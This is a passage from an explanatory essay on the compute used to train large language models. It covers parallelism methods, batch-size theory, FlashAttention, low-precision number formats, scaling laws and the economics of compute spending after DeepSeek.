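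The figure of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP works out to 9.5 trillion FLOP per second per chip, close to the P100's rated peak. Estimates that allow for idle time are lower, which probably explains the figure of 7 × 10¹⁸ usually given for the same run. With only eight chips, Vaswani and colleagues could show that the transformer saved compute, but not that it would work on thousands of chips. Later experiments suggest that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

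### Dividing one model among many chips

Training a model takes far more memory than storing its parameters. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter for a typical run with Adam. The parameter and its gradient take two bytes each in a 16-bit format, and the other twelve hold a more precise copy of the parameter and Adam's two running averages. For GPT-3 this comes to 2.8 trillion bytes, enough to fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The backward pass also needs the outputs of every layer, which take additional memory.

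The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The chips then average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, so their copies stay identical after each update. Each chip moves about two numbers per parameter per step, regardless of how many examples it processed. But the whole model must fit on one chip. Rajbhandari and his co-authors found that with 32 gigabytes of memory per chip, data parallelism ran out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters, however many chips were used.

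ZeRO removes the duplication. Each chip stores and updates only its own share of Adam's averages and the precise parameters. ZeRO can also split the gradients and finally the working copy of the parameters, which the chips then send each other just before computing each layer. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, memory per chip falls from 120 gigabytes to 31.4 with the first split, 16.6 with the second, and 1.9 with the third. The first two splits add no communication, but the third increases it by half because the chips have to collect the parameters separately for the forward and backward passes.

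That extra traffic can become a problem as the number of chips grows. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the case of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. When its developers went from 16 servers to 60 with this kind of splitting, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, apparently per chip. They had to tune a hybrid scheme to recover the speed.

Tensor parallelism instead divides the calculations within each layer. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) showed how to do this for transformers with little communication between chips. A feed-forward block multiplies its input by a matrix *A*, applies an activation function and multiplies the result by a matrix *B*. Each chip holds some of the columns of *A* and the matching rows of *B*, so it can carry out all three operations on its own part, and one all-reduce at the end adds the chips' results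 together. Splitting *A* by rows would force the chips to exchange results before the activation function, because applying that function to a sum is not the same as applying it to each part and then adding. Attention is easier to divide, since each chip can take a few of the heads.

This still takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In a model of GPT-3's size, each all-reduce combines about 25 million numbers per text, and the calculation can't continue until that is done. Tensor parallelism therefore works best among the chips in one server, which are connected by fast links. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used it across two servers for a model with 40 billion parameters, the chips ran at less than 5 per cent of their peak speed.

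Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication. Each chip holds a group of consecutive layers and passes only the output of its last layer to the next chip. The drawback is waiting, because the second chip can't start until the first has finished. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, reduced the wait by cutting each batch into micro-batches, so that the first chip can start on the second micro-batch while the second chip works on the first. With *K* chips and *M* micro-batches, the idle share of the time is

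(*K* − 1) ÷ (*M* + *K* − 1)

When a batch passes through four chips undivided, each chip is idle three-quarters of the time. Splitting the batch into 16 micro-batches reduces this to 16 per cent of the time. In tests on a transformer with an undivided batch, eight chips were only 1.3 times as fast as two. With 32 micro-batches, the eight chips were 6.3 times as fast as the same two-chip baseline. GPipe also saved memory by discarding most layer outputs and recalculating them in the backward pass, which generally adds about a third to the compute.

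Large runs combine these methods. In 2021, Narayanan and his co-authors used tensor parallelism within servers, pipelines between servers and data parallelism across copies of the model. On 3,072 Nvidia A100s, a model with a trillion parameters ran at 52 per cent of the chips' peak speed, fast enough to train it in about three months by their estimate. The 2019 version of Megatron had reached 76 per cent "scaling efficiency" on 512 chips, but that was relative to a single chip running at 30 per cent of its peak, so it ran at about 23 per cent of peak speed. The newer chips and larger model may account for some of the improvement. Narayanan and his colleagues also found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed.

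Mixture-of-experts models also use expert parallelism, which places different parts of a layer on different chips and sends each token to the parts that process it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model this way on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), communication between chips would have taken about as long as computation, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote a pipeline schedule that does both at once.

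Apart from small rounding differences, all these methods produce the same updates as a single enormous chip would. They don't help a model learn more from each FLOP, so their compute-equivalent gain is at most 1, but a run of GPT-3's size would have been impractical without some of them.

### The critical batch size

Doubling the number of chips under data parallelism means either halving the examples each chip processes per step, which tends to leave the chips underused, or doubling the batch. A larger batch speeds up training only if the model then needs fewer steps. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) worked out when this happens.

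The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of the true gradient, the average over all the data. Take a model with one parameter. Let *G* be the true gradient, σ² the variance of the gradient between examples, and *H* the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameter moves. Averaging over *B* examples cuts the variance to σ²/*B*. With learning rate ε, a step then lowers the loss by an average of

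ε*G*² − ½ε²*H*(*G*² + σ²/*B*)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. Choosing the best ε for each batch size gives

reduction in loss = (*G*²/2*H*) ÷ (1 + *B*₀/*B*), where *B*₀ = σ²/*G*²

A noise-free gradient would achieve the full *G*²/2*H*. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when *B* is much smaller than the noise scale, *B*₀, but adds almost nothing when *B* is much larger. With many parameters, the simplest version of *B*₀ is the sum of the variances divided by the squared length of the gradient. This is exact only if the loss curves equally in every direction, which it doesn't in practice.

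The trade-off for a whole run follows if *B*₀ stays constant. Let *S*min be the number of steps needed with noise-free gradients. Since each real step makes 1 ÷ (1 + *B*₀/*B*) as much progress, the run needs *S* = *S*min(1 + *B*₀/*B*) steps. The number of examples is *E* = *B* × *S*, which equals *E*min(1 + *B*/*B*₀) with *E*min = *B*₀ × *S*min. Therefore

(*S*/*S*min − 1) × (*E*/*E*min − 1) = (*B*₀/*B*) × (*B*/*B*₀) = 1

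The critical batch size is *E*min/*S*min, where *E*min is the minimum number of examples and *S*min is the minimum number of steps. A run at that size takes twice both minimums. For example, if the critical batch size is a million tokens and *S*min is 10,000 steps, then *E*min is 10 billion tokens.

| Batch size | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million tokens | 20,000 | 20 billion |
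| 10 million tokens | 11,000 | 110 billion |

If the number of chips grows in proportion to the batch size, the first tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as fast and uses 1.8 times the compute, while the second makes it only another 1.8 times as fast and multiplies the compute by 5.5 again.

McCandlish and his co-authors tested the theory by training models at many batch sizes, with the learning rate tuned for each. The curve fitted most tasks well, even with optimisers such as Adam that the derivation doesn't cover. The noise scale, which takes little compute to measure, predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. The useful batch size ranged from 20 images for a small image model to at least 10 million observations for a system that played the video game Dota 2. The full test would have taken too much compute for the Dota 2 system, so its figure is the batch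 size its developers used.

The critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise remains. In LSTM language models, it depended on the loss and hardly at all on the model's size. A larger run that reaches a lower loss can therefore use a larger batch, and so more chips. Meta started Llama 3.1 405B on batches of 4 million tokens, then moved to 8 million and finally to 16 million. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that small batches made early training more stable and larger ones made later training more efficient.

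### FlashAttention

A chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. This slows attention because attention produces a score for every pair of tokens. With a text of 8,192 tokens and 128 heads, as in Llama 3.1 405B, one layer's scores would take up 17 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. A standard implementation writes them to main memory and reads them back to apply the softmax.

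Many earlier attempts to speed up attention approximated the result to reduce the number of operations. *FlashAttention* (2022) explains that they often saved no time because they ignored the time spent moving data. Its method computes the exact result by loading small blocks of queries, keys and values into the fast memory on the chip itself and doing all the steps of attention there. The softmax divides by a total over a full row of scores, so the program keeps a running total and corrects its earlier results as each new block arrives. This way, it never has to store the full table of scores.

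With FlashAttention, the memory that attention needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. The number of operations still grows with the square, but *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the speed-up at two to three times over standard implementations. FlashAttention therefore increases the share of peak speed that a chip reaches.

### From 32 bits to 4

Shorter number formats raise a chip's peak speed, because it can multiply short numbers faster and move more of them at a time. Until the late 2010s, most training used 32 bits per number. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) showed how to do most of the computation in 16 bits without losing accuracy.

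Training in the 16-bit format FP16 can lose small updates to the parameters. Near 1, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a parameter of 1 changes nothing, even if it happens a thousand times. The solution was to keep a 32-bit master copy of the parameters and apply the updates to that. In one test, leaving out this copy reduced accuracy by 80 per cent in relative terms. Very small gradients also round to zero in FP16. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass helps prevent this by enlarging every gradient by the same factor, which the optimiser then divides out. BF16, a newer 16-bit format, makes this scaling unnecessary. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, BF16 covers the same range as 32-bit numbers but is about eight times coarser than FP16.

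To store numbers in 8 bits, the program has to scale each group of them to fit the format's narrow range, and if one number is thousands of times larger than the rest, the rest may round to zero. DeepSeek-V3's developers reduced this problem by giving every group of 128 activations and every block of 128 by 128 parameters its own scale. They also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent in a test. To correct this, they moved the partial sums to 32-bit registers at regular intervals. They kept attention, normalisation and a few other sensitive parts in higher precision.

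In principle, 8-bit multiplication is twice as fast as BF16 multiplication. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, and found that the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the BF16 result. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no large open-source model had used 8-bit training before DeepSeek-V3, although Nvidia's software had supported it for some time.

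A 4-bit number in Nvidia's NVFP4 format can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each group of 16 numbers shares a scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that training diverged when every linear layer used this format, so Nvidia kept about 15 per cent of these layers, mostly near the end of the network, in higher precision. It also rounded gradients up or down at random, so that a gradient of 2.25, for example, becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, which averages 2.25. A model with 12 billion parameters trained this way on 10 trillion tokens ended with a loss about 1.5 per cent higher than its 8-bit counterpart. It scored 62.58 per cent against 62.62 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and did somewhat worse on coding.

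Nvidia has since used the method at a much larger scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. At three points, Nvidia copied the model and continued training the copy in BF16. The copies' loss differed from the main run's by less than 0.4 per cent on average. The main run became unstable at one stage, but the BF16 copy also diverged, so the shorter number format was probably not the cause.

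Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers four to six times as fast as BF16 ones, but *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model became only about 20 per cent faster. Only some of the matrix multiplications ran in 4 bits, and the rest of the work took as long as before. Larger models may gain more, since they spend more of their time on large multiplications.

### Large runs in practice

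Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B is one of the most detailed for a run of this size. The run used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Groups of 8 chips split each layer, 16 such groups formed a pipeline, and 128 copies of the pipeline divided the batch. For the final phase, with texts of up to 131,072 tokens, Meta also divided each text among 16 groups of chips.

| Chips | Text length (tokens) | Copies of the model | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Share of peak speed |
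|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 64 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 128 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 8 | 380 | 38% |

Doubling the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384 made training 1.86 times as fast. Meta attributes the shortfall to keeping the batch at 16 million tokens. Each copy of the model then had 16 texts per step instead of 32, and a pipeline with less work spends more of its time filling and emptying. In a simple 16-stage pipeline with one text per micro-batch, the chips would have been idle almost half the time. Meta avoided this by giving each chip several separate groups of layers, which shortens the idle time. At 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, the whole run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 67 days on 16,384 chips without interruptions.

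The job stopped 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of those stops were unplanned, or about one every three hours. Faults in the graphics chips and their memory caused 58.7 per cent of the unplanned stops. That is only about one fault per chip every ten years, but the chips work in lockstep, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart. Meta saved its progress frequently and automated most of the repairs, so staff had to make significant repairs by hand only three times, and more than 90 per cent of the time was still spent on useful training.

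A run of this size might not have worked without better reliability. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an earlier finding by Meta that jobs on 1,024 chips failed every 7.9 hours on average. At the same failure rate per chip, a job on 16 times as many chips would fail about every half hour.

Other companies have reported higher efficiency. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips at 55.2 per cent of their peak speed, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). In a later run on 9,600 chips, useful training took up 97 per cent of the time over three months.

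The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active per token. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about an eleventh of Llama's total.

For the reinforcement learning that followed, Reflection used 10,500 Nvidia GB300s. Over four weeks, the chips generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks for the model to learn from. The attempts don't depend on each other, so this work is easier to spread over many chips than a single pass through a model.

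## Why did better algorithms lead developers to use more compute?

A developer that learns to train the same model with a third of the compute can use less compute or train a better model. Developers have done both. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price. But the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year while algorithms improved, so frontier developers mostly used the gains for more ambitious runs. One reason is that they had learned to predict how much a larger run would improve a model.

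### Scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, fitted formulas to the loss of transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5 per cent, given enough data and training. Ten times the compute, split optimally between model size and data, lowered it by about 11 per cent. The trends showed no sign of levelling off at the largest sizes tested. The model's shape mattered little, since a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Developers could therefore expect to improve a model simply by enlarging it.

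Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put model size *N* and training tokens *D* into a single formula that researchers still use:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many small runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted them to data they had reconstructed from one of Hoffmann's graphs:

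*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2,085.43/*D*^0.3658

Since training compute *C* is about 6 × *N* × *D*, a developer with a fixed budget can enlarge the model only by training it on less text. The split is best when a slightly larger model would lower the second term by exactly as much as the lost text would raise the third, which happens when α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β. The best *N* therefore grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)) and the best *D* as *C*^(α/(α+β)). With these constants the exponents are 0.51 and 0.49, so model size and data should grow almost equally fast.

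### From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla

Kaplan's team had instead estimated that the best model size grew as *C*^0.73 and the data only as *C*^0.27, so a thousand times the compute called for a model 155 times as large but only 6.5 times as much text. The number of consecutive training steps hardly grew, because larger batches could take up most of the extra text. This approach suited developers that could buy more chips but could not wait years for a result.

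The recipe influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, both trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters but trained on only 270 billion tokens.

If the recipe had been right, larger runs might soon have stopped producing better models. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that two of their formulas would eventually contradict each other, because data grew so slowly that the compute formula would predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. The contradiction would begin at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, though this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way, and they speculated that transformers might reach their best possible performance there. GPT-3 came within a factor of three of that amount a few months later. To avoid the conflict, data would have had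 to grow roughly as *C*^0.54, which is close to what Hoffmann's team later recommended.

Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Models that were too small could not make use of all their training text, and models that were too large saw too little text, so the lowest loss lay in between. This method and two others found that the best model size grew as compute raised to a power between 0.46 and 0.50. A compute-optimal model (one with the lowest loss for its budget) needed about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two.

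DeepMind tested the recipe by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the training text. The table splits each model's loss into its parts, using the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. It also gives the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
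| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for finite model size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects and worse on four. It also raised the average score on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, from 54.4 to 65.1 per cent. Because it was smaller, it needed much less compute to run. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla used AdamW where Gopher had used Adam, a change that Hoffmann and colleagues found lowered the loss, and its mix of training text was slightly different. They also had only these two comparable runs at full size. Still, their forecast was correct for a model more than four times as large as any they had used to make it.

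The formula predicts only a 1.3 per cent difference in loss between the two models, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. This helps explain why a developer might pay ten times as much for a loss that is only a few per cent lower.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated why the recipes differed. Hoffmann's team had blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which did not shrink the step size at the right pace for shorter runs. After more than 900 training runs, Porian's team concluded that the schedule made little difference. They first reproduced Kaplan's original exponent of 0.88 (0.73 after a correction for batch size), getting about 0.85. Counting the compute of the model's last layer, which Kaplan had left out, lowered it to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the initial period in which the step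 size rises, then lowered it to 0.60. Adjusting the batch size and optimiser settings to each model's size brought it to about 0.50.

All three flaws distorted the results most in small models. Leaving out the last layer, for instance, understated compute by about 10 per cent in the largest models tested and 90 per cent in the smallest. An error that shrinks with model size changes the slope of the fitted line, which makes predictions less accurate the further a developer extends the line. Developers who use small runs to plan large ones therefore have to tune the small runs carefully.

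Hoffmann's analysis also contained an error. The program that fitted the formula stopped too early, and the resulting constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the paper's other two methods. Besiroglu's team refitted the formula and got about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that Hoffmann's published parameter counts differed from those implied by the described architectures by up to 15.2 per cent. The ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

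Switching to the new recipe saved compute, and it saved more at larger budgets, where the two recipes differ most. Yet training runs grew after 2022, and many used more than 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B used about 39. A developer with many customers has a reason to train a smaller model on more tokens, even though this takes more training compute, because a smaller model uses less compute each time someone runs it. By the refitted formula, a model half the optimal size for Gopher's budget can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens. That takes about 26 per cent more training compute, but the model then needs half as much compute to generate each token.

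### Forecasting a large run

Developers can try many settings on small models, but they can usually train the largest only once. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that extensive tuning was not feasible at GPT-4's size, so OpenAI built training methods that behaved predictably as models grew. It used the same methods to train smaller models, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve relating their loss *L* to their compute *C*, *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any of its results, OpenAI extended the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. The report calls the prediction highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

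Based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, the largest of these pilot runs used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total. A hundred runs of that size would add only 1 per cent to GPT-4's training compute. Developers can use such runs to compare architectures and optimisers, drop those whose advantage shrinks as models get larger, and estimate the result of the full run before starting it. During the full run, engineers can also compare the loss with the forecast curve, and if the loss drifts above it, something has probably gone wrong.

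Loss only indirectly measures the abilities customers pay for. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. On some tasks, the trend even reversed. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 did much better.

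Multiple-choice results are especially hard to forecast, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains. Whether a model picks the right answer depends on the probability it gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but not if one of them gets 0.5, even though the loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Scaling laws thus removed much of the technical risk of a large run but less of the commercial risk.

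### When efficiency raises the demand for compute

Predictable returns make a large run safer, but they do not by themselves explain why a more efficient method should make it larger. That depends on how quickly a model's value grows with its quality. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of the training algorithms, and let *C* be the compute of a run, so that *AC* is the effective compute, or the amount an older method would have needed for the same result. Suppose each FLOP costs *p* and the finished model is worth *k*(*AC*)^γ. Here *k* reflects the size of the market, and γ lies between 0 and 1, so extra effective compute adds less and less value. The developer's profit is

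*k*(*AC*)^γ − *pC*

Profit is highest when the last FLOP adds exactly as much value as it costs, which means γ*kA*^γ × *C*^(γ−1) = *p*. Solving for *C* gives

*C* = (γ*kA*^γ ÷ *p*)^(1/(1−γ))

The best amount of compute therefore grows as *A*^(γ/(1−γ)). Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, but they also make each additional FLOP more valuable, and in this version of the model the second effect always outweighs the first.

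Other assumptions about value lead to other results. If value is *k* × log(*AC*), each doubling of effective compute adds the same value, and the best *C* is *k*/*p*, which does not depend on *A*. If customers want quality *T* and will pay nothing for more, the developer needs only *AC* = *T*, so compute falls as 1/*A*. The table shows how a threefold gain in efficiency changes the best amount of compute.

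| Value of the model | Best compute grows as | Effect of tripling efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, γ = 0.75 | *A*³ | 27 times as much |
| Power law, γ = 0.5 | *A* | 3 times as much |
| Power law, γ = 0.25 | *A*^(1/3) | 1.4 times as much |
| Logarithmic | constant | no change |
| Fixed target | 1/*A* | a third as much |

The historical record looks like the power-law case. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* estimates, with great uncertainty, that pretraining efficiency improves about threefold a year. If developers had been aiming for a fixed target, the compute used to train leading models would have fallen by two-thirds every year. If value had been logarithmic and the market unchanging, developers would have spent the same amount on each new run, and compute would have grown only as chips became cheaper. The cost of frontier runs actually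 rose 3.5-fold a year. If efficiency and chip prices were the only things that changed, these growth rates would imply a γ of about 0.46.

Amodei illustrates scaling with invented numbers that suggest the logarithmic case, in which each tenfold increase in training cost adds the same 20 percentage points. A $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. Amodei argues that companies respond to a better algorithm by spending more, because the harder tasks are worth much more than the easier ones. In his account, another factor of ten may be the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD. If value were instead proportional to the share of tasks solved, a better algorithm would leave spending unchanged. The disagreement over whether efficiency raises spending is largely about how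 much more people will pay for the most capable model than for the next best.

### DeepSeek's cheap models

For a day in January 2025, investors took the opposite view, that developers would buy fewer chips if they needed far less compute to build a good model. DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and claimed that it rivalled American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, erasing $600 billion of its market value, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025).

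According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. Amodei argued that this fit an existing trend, estimating that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. The $6 million DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final training run. The company reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth roughly $1 billion, which it also used for research.

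Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the panic by invoking the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Epoch AI agreed with the conclusion but not with the analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use, though the outcome varies between markets. Epoch AI argued that the effect of cheaper AI depends on whether AI can replace other things people spend money on, such as human labour. If it can do so easily, cheaper AI will attract a larger share of spending; otherwise, people will spend the savings elsewhere.

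Epoch AI expected better algorithms to increase spending in two ways. They let a developer get more from its largest training run, which makes that run more attractive, and they make AI services cheaper and better, so customers use them more. The first effect requires methods that still work at large scale. Epoch AI expected V3's main innovations to meet this requirement, including its more compact way of storing the results of attention. It expected less from distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, because distillation mostly gives more people access to existing abilities.

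It also described how the trend could end. Computers grew from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000, but then their share fell even though they kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people had what they needed. AI could follow the same path if it stalled at the level of chatbots. But if AI could replace workers in general, spending on compute could rise towards the 60 per cent of national income that now goes to labour, about 100 times its current share. In the simple model, γ may stay high as long as better AI models open new markets, then drop sharply.

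Spending kept rising after R1. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had raised their combined capital spending from $151 billion in 2023 to $246 billion in 2024, according to Financial Times figures in Harici's *Big Tech’s $300 billion AI spending spree set to reshape 2025*. Within two weeks of the Nvidia crash, they had announced plans to spend about $325 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek Fails to Deter $325 Billion Gamble of the Century* (2025). *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, rejected the idea that cheaper models would reduce overall spending. By that autumn, Amazon expected to spend $125 billion for the year, up from a planned $105 billion, CFO Dive reported.

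The increases continued in 2026. In February, the four companies forecast spending about $650 billion that year. By October, their combined guidance was $720 to $740 billion, and they had spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*.

These figures rule out the prediction that a large efficiency gain would make the biggest buyers cut back, but they are weaker evidence that the gain made them buy more. The companies announced their 2025 plans so soon after R1 that they had probably settled most of them beforehand. Capital spending also covers much more than training, including data centres for running models and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Anthropic's compute bill is a closer measure of training spending, though it also includes running models for customers. It has grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, according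 to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Other reasons to buy more compute

Competition could have produced the same record even if better algorithms did nothing to increase spending on compute. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) described the companies as pursuing dominance in a young market. Suppose two companies use the same algorithms and divide a market worth *V* in proportion to their effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency *A* times physical compute *C*. The first company's share is *AC*₁ ÷ (*AC*₁ + *AC*₂), and *A* cancels out. Each company does best by spending *V*/4 on compute, however efficient the algorithms are. If the companies expect the market to be worth three times as much, they spend three times as much. New algorithms would then improve models without affecting how much compute the companies buy.

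Investor expectations could also drive spending, since companies can build ahead of their revenue as long as shareholders and lenders believe the revenue will come. By October 2026 shareholders were less patient. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Slower growth in Google's search business was part of the reason. Alphabet still planned to increase its capital spending significantly in 2027, so stock market pressure alone can't explain its plans.

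A third explanation is that customers want more computation than the companies can supply. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Meta expected to make its AI agent, Muse, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to Fitzgerald. In the same quarter, it raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. Meta evidently saw efficiency as a way to make a popular service profitable rather than as a reason to own fewer chips. But growing use of AI services can fill data centres without leading to larger training runs.

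It isn't possible to tell from the overall figures how much each of these forces contributed, because efficiency, competition, investment and use all rose together. The profit model reproduces the observed growth in training costs if value follows a power law with a γ of 0.46 and the market stays constant. It fits equally well if value is logarithmic and the market's size, *k*, grows 3.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cause most of the growth in the power-law version, but none in the logarithmic one unless they also make the market grow. More compute may also lead to better algorithms, since developers use much of their compute for the experiments that produce them.

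A cleaner test would need one developer to gain an efficiency advantage while its rivals, funding and customers stayed the same. R1 did not provide one, because DeepSeek's competitors were already expanding when it published its methods, and they could adopt those methods too.

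## Do the gains from past breakthroughs grow with compute?

The profit model described algorithmic efficiency with a single number, *A*, that was the same for small and large runs. But some advances may save a larger share of the compute in larger runs. Such advances would give developers another reason to scale up. They would also mean that some of the progress that seems to come from new inventions comes from a few old ones whose benefits grow with compute. Researchers have looked for this pattern in published results and in experiments that retrain old designs alongside new ones. They usually measure the savings as compute-equivalent gain.

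### An eight-month halving time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. All of them measured the loss on Penn Treebank or on one of two collections of Wikipedia articles, which researchers had used as tests for years. To estimate a rate of progress, Ho's team took Hoffmann's formula for the loss and let every parameter and every token become more productive over time:

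*L* = *A*/(*N* × e^(*nY*))^α + *B*/(*D* × e^(*dY*))^β

Here *Y* is the number of years since a reference date, and *n* and *d* are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The preferred version has no floor *E*, because the data were too noisy to estimate one. Effective compute is proportional to effective parameters times effective data, so the two growth rates add. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

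The actual estimate was close to that. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten versions of the formula that best predicted held-out models gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

From 2014 to 2023, this trend adds up to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues urge caution about the 22,000-fold figure because no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

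They also divided the improvement in loss among its causes using Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. They attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. The algorithmic share was about 41 per cent between a recurrent network from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016, but only 7 per cent between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

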